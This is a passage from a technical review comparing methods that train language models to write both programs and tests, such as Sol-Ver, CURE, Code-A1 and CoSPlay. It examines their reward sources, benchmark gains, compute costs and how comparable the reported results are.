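| CoVer (2026) | One 7B model in both roles | Tests that give information about program quality | Model's prediction | Ground-truth tests |
| ZeroCoder (2026) | One model in both roles, such as Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Agreement, with a bonus for catching altered programs | Model's prediction | Neither, or ten trusted problems in one version |
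| Code-A1 (March 2026) | Two Qwen2.5-Coder models, 1.5B to 7B each | Opposing | Prediction, corrected by a reference program | Reference program |
| CoSPlay (May 2026) | None | Mutual repair of programs and tests | Agreement of at least three in four predictions | Neither |

Several of these papers claim to work without some form of ground truth, but the form differs. CURE needs ground-truth tests but not reference programs, and Code-A1 does roughly the reverse. Wang and colleagues say Code-A1's rewards "eliminate reliance on static human-annotated test suites". This is true of the rewards, but every task needs a reference program, and the only data they describe for the Tester's initial fine-tuning use the supplied tests as target answers.

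Sol-Ver needs no tests or solutions. Lin and colleagues take the templates for its generated problems from the training sets of MBPP, APPS and CodeContests, and MBPP is also one of their two evaluation benchmarks. The model therefore trains on problems written in the style of MBPP's evaluation problems, although this doesn't leak the answers.

CoSPlay uses no trusted tests or programs while it solves a problem. But if the underlying model is CURE-7B, the result still depends on the ground-truth tests used to train it. Hu and colleagues also ran their ablations on samples from the four benchmarks they report results on, so ground truth may have influenced settings such as the number of repair rounds.

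Papers use the term "ground truth" differently. Hu and colleagues list 22,000 items of ground-truth data for AceCoder, which trains a Coder on automatically generated tests. In the Code-A1 paper, Wang and colleagues classify AceCoder as a method that generates tests from a description and filters them with a stronger model's solution. Those tests are more reliable than a small model's own, but if the stronger model misreads the description, tests that share its mistake would pass the filter.

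### Gains from a single attempt

The next table shows the share of problems that six of the systems each solved in one attempt, before and after training. If a row covers several benchmarks, the score is their unweighted average.

| System and starting model | Benchmarks | Untrained | Trained | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol-Ver, Llama 3.1 8B | MBPP | 38.6% | 41.0% | 2.4 |
| Sol-Ver, Llama 3.1 8B | LiveCodeBench | 18.2% | 27.2% | 9.0 |
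| Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Three coding benchmarks | 56.6% | 61.6% | 5.0 |
| CURE, Qwen2.5 7B | Five coding benchmarks | 30.2% | 34.5% | 4.3 |
| CURE, Qwen2.5 14B | Same five | 35.8% | 42.1% | 6.3 |
| CURE, Qwen3 4B | Same five | 63.4% | 64.9% | 1.5 |
| RLAnything, 7B Coder | LiveBench, LiveCodeBench, CodeContests | 26.5% | 34.9% | 8.4 |
| ZeroCoder, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, no trusted problems | Coding average | 34.7% | 39.8% | 5.1 |
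| Code-A1, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | HumanEval+, MBPP+, BigCodeBench | 51.2% | 57.0% | 5.7 |
| Code-A1, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | Same three | 60.8% | 66.2% | 5.3 |
| Code-A1, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Same three | 68.4% | 70.7% | 2.4 |

CURE's headline gain of 5.3 points is the average for its 7B and 14B models. With Best-of-N, the same two models gained 9.0 points. The 4B reasoning model gained only 1.5 points in single attempts and 1.8 with Best-of-N. Wang and colleagues suggest that long reasoning already provides much of the available benefit. Shorter training could also explain the smaller gain, since they trained this model for only 50 steps and the other two for 350.

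### Sol-Ver round by round

Sol-Ver's headline gains of 19.63% for code and 17.49% for tests are relative, and the arithmetic behind them appears inconsistent. The code score on LiveCodeBench rose from 18.23% to 27.24%. Lin and colleagues give the relative gain as 33.08%, which is the increase divided by the final score. Dividing by the starting score, as is usual, gives 49.4%. The average relative gain for code over the two benchmarks would then be about 28%, so the headline figure of 19.63% understates the improvement.

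The headline figure for tests matches the average relative fall in the share of faulty programs that pass the generated tests. Test accuracy rose much more, by 21% on MBPP and 106% on LiveCodeBench relative to the starting scores. The scores for each round are clearer than either headline figure. Each round has a fine-tuning stage (SFT) and a preference-training stage (DPO).

| Measure | Untrained | Round 1 SFT | Round 1 DPO | Round 2 SFT | Round 2 DPO | Round 3 SFT | Round 3 DPO |
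|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP problems solved | 38.60 | 38.60 | 40.80 | 38.60 | 40.80 | 40.80 | 41.00 |
| MBPP test accuracy | 42.68 | 49.01 | 49.50 | 50.69 | 51.01 | 51.54 | 51.76 |
| MBPP faulty programs that pass | 12.75 | 12.57 | 10.32 | 10.12 | 10.06 | 9.80 | 9.60 |
| LiveCodeBench problems solved | 18.23 | 24.86 | 25.97 | 25.12 | 26.38 | 26.41 | 27.24 |
| LiveCodeBench test accuracy | 20.14 | 36.43 | 37.09 | 39.40 | 40.65 | 41.25 | 41.50 |
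| LiveCodeBench faulty programs that pass | 20.76 | 20.65 | 19.34 | 19.28 | 19.05 | 18.94 | 18.63 |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. On MBPP, the second and third rounds together added 0.2 points to the code score, which is one problem out of 500. On LiveCodeBench, they added 1.3 of the 9.0 points gained. An improved Tester could have produced better training data for the Coder only in these later rounds, so the table is only weak evidence that the two roles keep improving each other.

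Part of the first-round jump may come from learning the expected answer format rather than from finding correct programs. Lin and colleagues started from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has not been trained to follow instructions, and prompted it with three worked examples. Fine-tuning on thousands of well-formed answers would teach such a model the format even if some of the answers were wrong. Fine-tuning the same model on unfiltered programs and tests would show how much the agreement check added.

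An example from Lin and colleagues shows that the model improved at following instructions but still made mistakes. The task is to return a greatest common divisor in the form `GCD(a, b)= result`. For 20 and 25, the first-round model expected the number 5. The third-round model expected `GCD(20, 25) = 5`, which has an extra space before the equals sign, so a program that followed the description exactly would fail this test.

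### Code-A1 and ordinary training on supplied tests

Code-A1 includes a control that Sol-Ver lacks, a Coder trained on the supplied tests. This control helps separate the effect of generated tests from the effect of reinforcement learning in general, which a comparison with an untrained model can't do. At 7B, the control averages 70.37, compared with 68.35 for the untrained model and 70.72 for Code-A1.

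Ordinary training therefore achieves 2.02 points of Code-A1's 2.37-point gain. The proportion is similar for the smaller models, at 87% for 1.5B and 81% for 3B. Code-A1 also uses far more compute to get the rest, since it writes 64 test suites for each task and trains a second model. Wang and colleagues don't compare the two at equal compute.

A trained Tester can also help after training, by choosing among finished programs. In the Code-A1 paper, Wang and colleagues tried this with their 3B models, using 16 programs and 16 test suites for each problem:

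| Coder | No selection | Untrained Tester | Code-A1's Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60.84 | 65.13 | 65.82 |
| Code-A1 | 66.15 | 67.45 | 67.81 |

Selection with an untrained Coder and Tester adds 4.3 points to the untrained Coder's single-attempt score, while training the Coder adds 5.3. When selection is used with both Coders, the trained one leads by only about two points. Replacing the untrained Tester with the trained one adds 0.7 points for the untrained Coder and 0.4 for the trained Coder.

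That is a small gain from training a second model, but the experiment may underestimate the benefit. Code-A1's Tester is trained to write tests for a program it can see, but during selection it sees only the task description. Wang and colleagues don't report selection with the white-box Tester. It would need a separate set of tests for each program, which would make counts of passed tests harder to compare.

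### CoSPlay and the value of training

Hu and colleagues evaluated CoSPlay, which does not update model weights, and CURE's published models on 1,345 problems from LiveBench, LiveCodeBench, CodeContests and CodeForces. The comparison uses the same starting models throughout, so it is more informative than comparing figures from separate papers. The table gives Best-of-N accuracy averaged over all problems.

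| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, untrained | 22.1% | 33.2% |
| Best-of-N after CURE's training | 32.9% | 41.8% |
| CoSPlay, untrained | 33.2% | 42.0% |
| CoSPlay after CURE's training | 38.6% | 46.2% |

CoSPlay raises the untrained 7B model's score by 11.1 points, putting it 0.3 points ahead of CURE-7B. That lead amounts to about four problems, so the two are effectively tied. CURE-7B scores higher on LiveBench, and CoSPlay is slightly ahead on the other three benchmarks.

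The last row of the table shows that CURE's training still improves results when CoSPlay is used. For the 7B model, training adds 10.8 points with plain Best-of-N and 5.4 with CoSPlay. CoSPlay adds 5.7 points to CURE-7B, about half of what it adds to the untrained model. Roughly half of each method's benefit therefore overlaps with the other's. The 14B results show the same pattern, with training adding 8.6 points under Best-of-N and 4.2 under CoSPlay.

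The overlap probably lies mostly in the tests. Hu and colleagues also used each Tester to choose among programs from the untrained 7B model. Selection reached 22.1% with that model's own tests, 31.0% with CURE-7B's tests, and 31.9% with tests from CoSPlay's repaired pool. Better tests alone thus account for 8.9 points of CURE's 10.8-point gain, and its better programs add the other 1.9. CURE learns once to write useful tests, while CoSPlay filters and repairs a new set for every problem.

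That repeated work uses many tokens. On samples of 200 problems, CoSPlay with the 7B model generated an average of 682,000 tokens per problem and solved 37.2%. Best-of-N with 16 programs and 16 tests used about 24,000 tokens and solved 26.5%. More sampling alone doesn't explain the extra accuracy, because Best-of-N with 256 programs and 256 tests used 745,000 tokens and solved only 22.5%. A version of CoSPlay without voting on expected outputs or repairing tests used 90,000 tokens and solved 32.5%.

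Training is therefore worthwhile when many people will use the model on many problems, or when they want one quick answer. In Hu and colleagues' evaluation, CURE's training raised the 7B model's single-attempt accuracy from 19.0% to 22.5%, with no extra computation per problem afterwards. CoSPlay suits a few hard problems that have no trusted tests. A larger model is a third option, since the untrained 14B model with plain Best-of-N also scores 33.2% and uses a small fraction of the tokens that CoSPlay does.

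The tie in average accuracy also doesn't show whether the two methods solve the same problems. CURE's ground-truth tests can correct some misreadings that CoSPlay would reinforce. CoSPlay could gain more on careless mistakes and CURE more on consistent misreadings, and their averages over the 1,345 problems could still match. Hu and colleagues don't break down the results by type of mistake.

### How far the results are comparable

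Small differences in evaluation can reverse a ranking. On CURE's own benchmarks, its 4B reasoning model solves 64.9% of problems on average and its 7B model 34.5%. When Wang and colleagues tested both for the Code-A1 paper, the 4B model averaged 58.3% and the 7B model 64.3%. The different benchmarks hardly explain why the 4B model went from 30 points ahead to six points behind on generally easier tasks. The Code-A1 paper gives no reason, but a limit on response length may have cut off the 4B model's reasoning, or the model may have handled the prompt format badly.

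Different starting models probably explain why Code-A1's 7B Coder model outscores CURE's 14B model in the same comparison, 70.72 to 68.05. Code-A1 starts from Qwen2.5-Coder, which is specialised for programming, and CURE from the general Qwen2.5. Before Code-A1's training, the 7B Coder model already scored 68.35, more than CURE's trained 14B model. Wang and colleagues take the result as a sign that separate, competing models learn more efficiently, but acknowledge that the different starting models confound the comparison.

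A weak starting point can also make a gain look large. In Hu and colleagues' evaluation, Absolute Zero raised the single-attempt accuracy of Qwen2.5-Coder 14B from 6.7% to 25.1%. The starting model hadn't been trained to follow instructions, and the standard instruction-tuned version scored 26.5%, so most of the 18-point gain could come from learning to answer in a usable form. The 7B model rose from 3.0% to 10.2%, while its instruction-tuned version scored 20.0%. The Absolute Zero paper reports higher scores, but it used other benchmarks and prompts, so the two sets of results don't conflict.

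Scoring methods differ as well. Lin and colleagues score one answer per problem, which the model generates by choosing the most probable token at each step. In the Code-A1 paper, Wang and colleagues average the scores of 32 random samples, which gives a steadier estimate of the model's typical accuracy. Neither method measures how much the result would change if the researchers repeated the training.

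That uncertainty matters for the smallest gaps. Code-A1's advantage over supplied tests is 0.72 points at 1.5B, 1.01 at 3B and 0.35 at 7B, with one training run per condition. In the CoVer experiments, two independent runs of the same method differed by 0.6 points. Code-A1's lead at all three sizes is mild evidence of a real advantage, but the 7B gap is too small to mean much by itself.

Contamination, where a model has seen the benchmark problems in its original training, is harder to assess. HumanEval and MBPP date from 2021, years before any of these starting models. LiveCodeBench's newer problems avoid contamination only for models trained before the problems appeared, and CURE and CoSPlay both use a fixed older version with 511 problems. Contamination should inflate scores both before and after reinforcement learning, so the gains are more trustworthy than the absolute scores. However,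 reinforcement learning could still help a model reproduce a solution it has partly memorised.

Nearly all the models have 14B parameters or fewer, and the benefits seem to shrink as models get stronger. Replacing GPT-4o-mini's own tests with those from CURE's 4B Tester in Best-of-N raised accuracy by 5.5 points on average, compared with 1.8 points for the stronger GPT-4.1-mini. CoSPlay adds 2.5 points to DeepSeek-V3.2, a 685B model, although it adds 10.7 on CodeForces, the hardest benchmark. Hu and colleagues argue that the method works best for models of intermediate strength, because a model that is too weak writes mostly false tests, and a very strong one leaves little to repair, so further changes mainly add noise. By that argument, a strong model needs harder problems to benefit.

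Apart from Self-play SWE-RL, the systems also train on narrow tasks, mostly single functions or short competition programs whose tests need only an input and an output. Wang and colleagues note that Code-A1's format excludes tests of programs that keep state between calls, and Lin and colleagues leave anything larger than a function to future work. In larger software, a test may have to set up files, databases or several interacting components, and the Coder and Tester have more opportunities to misread what the user wants.

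Sol-Ver came out of an internship at Meta, which also developed Self-play SWE-RL, and two of CURE's five authors list an affiliation with ByteDance's Seed group. But Sol-Ver and CURE are experiments on openly available models, and they don't show whether Meta or ByteDance trains its own products this way.
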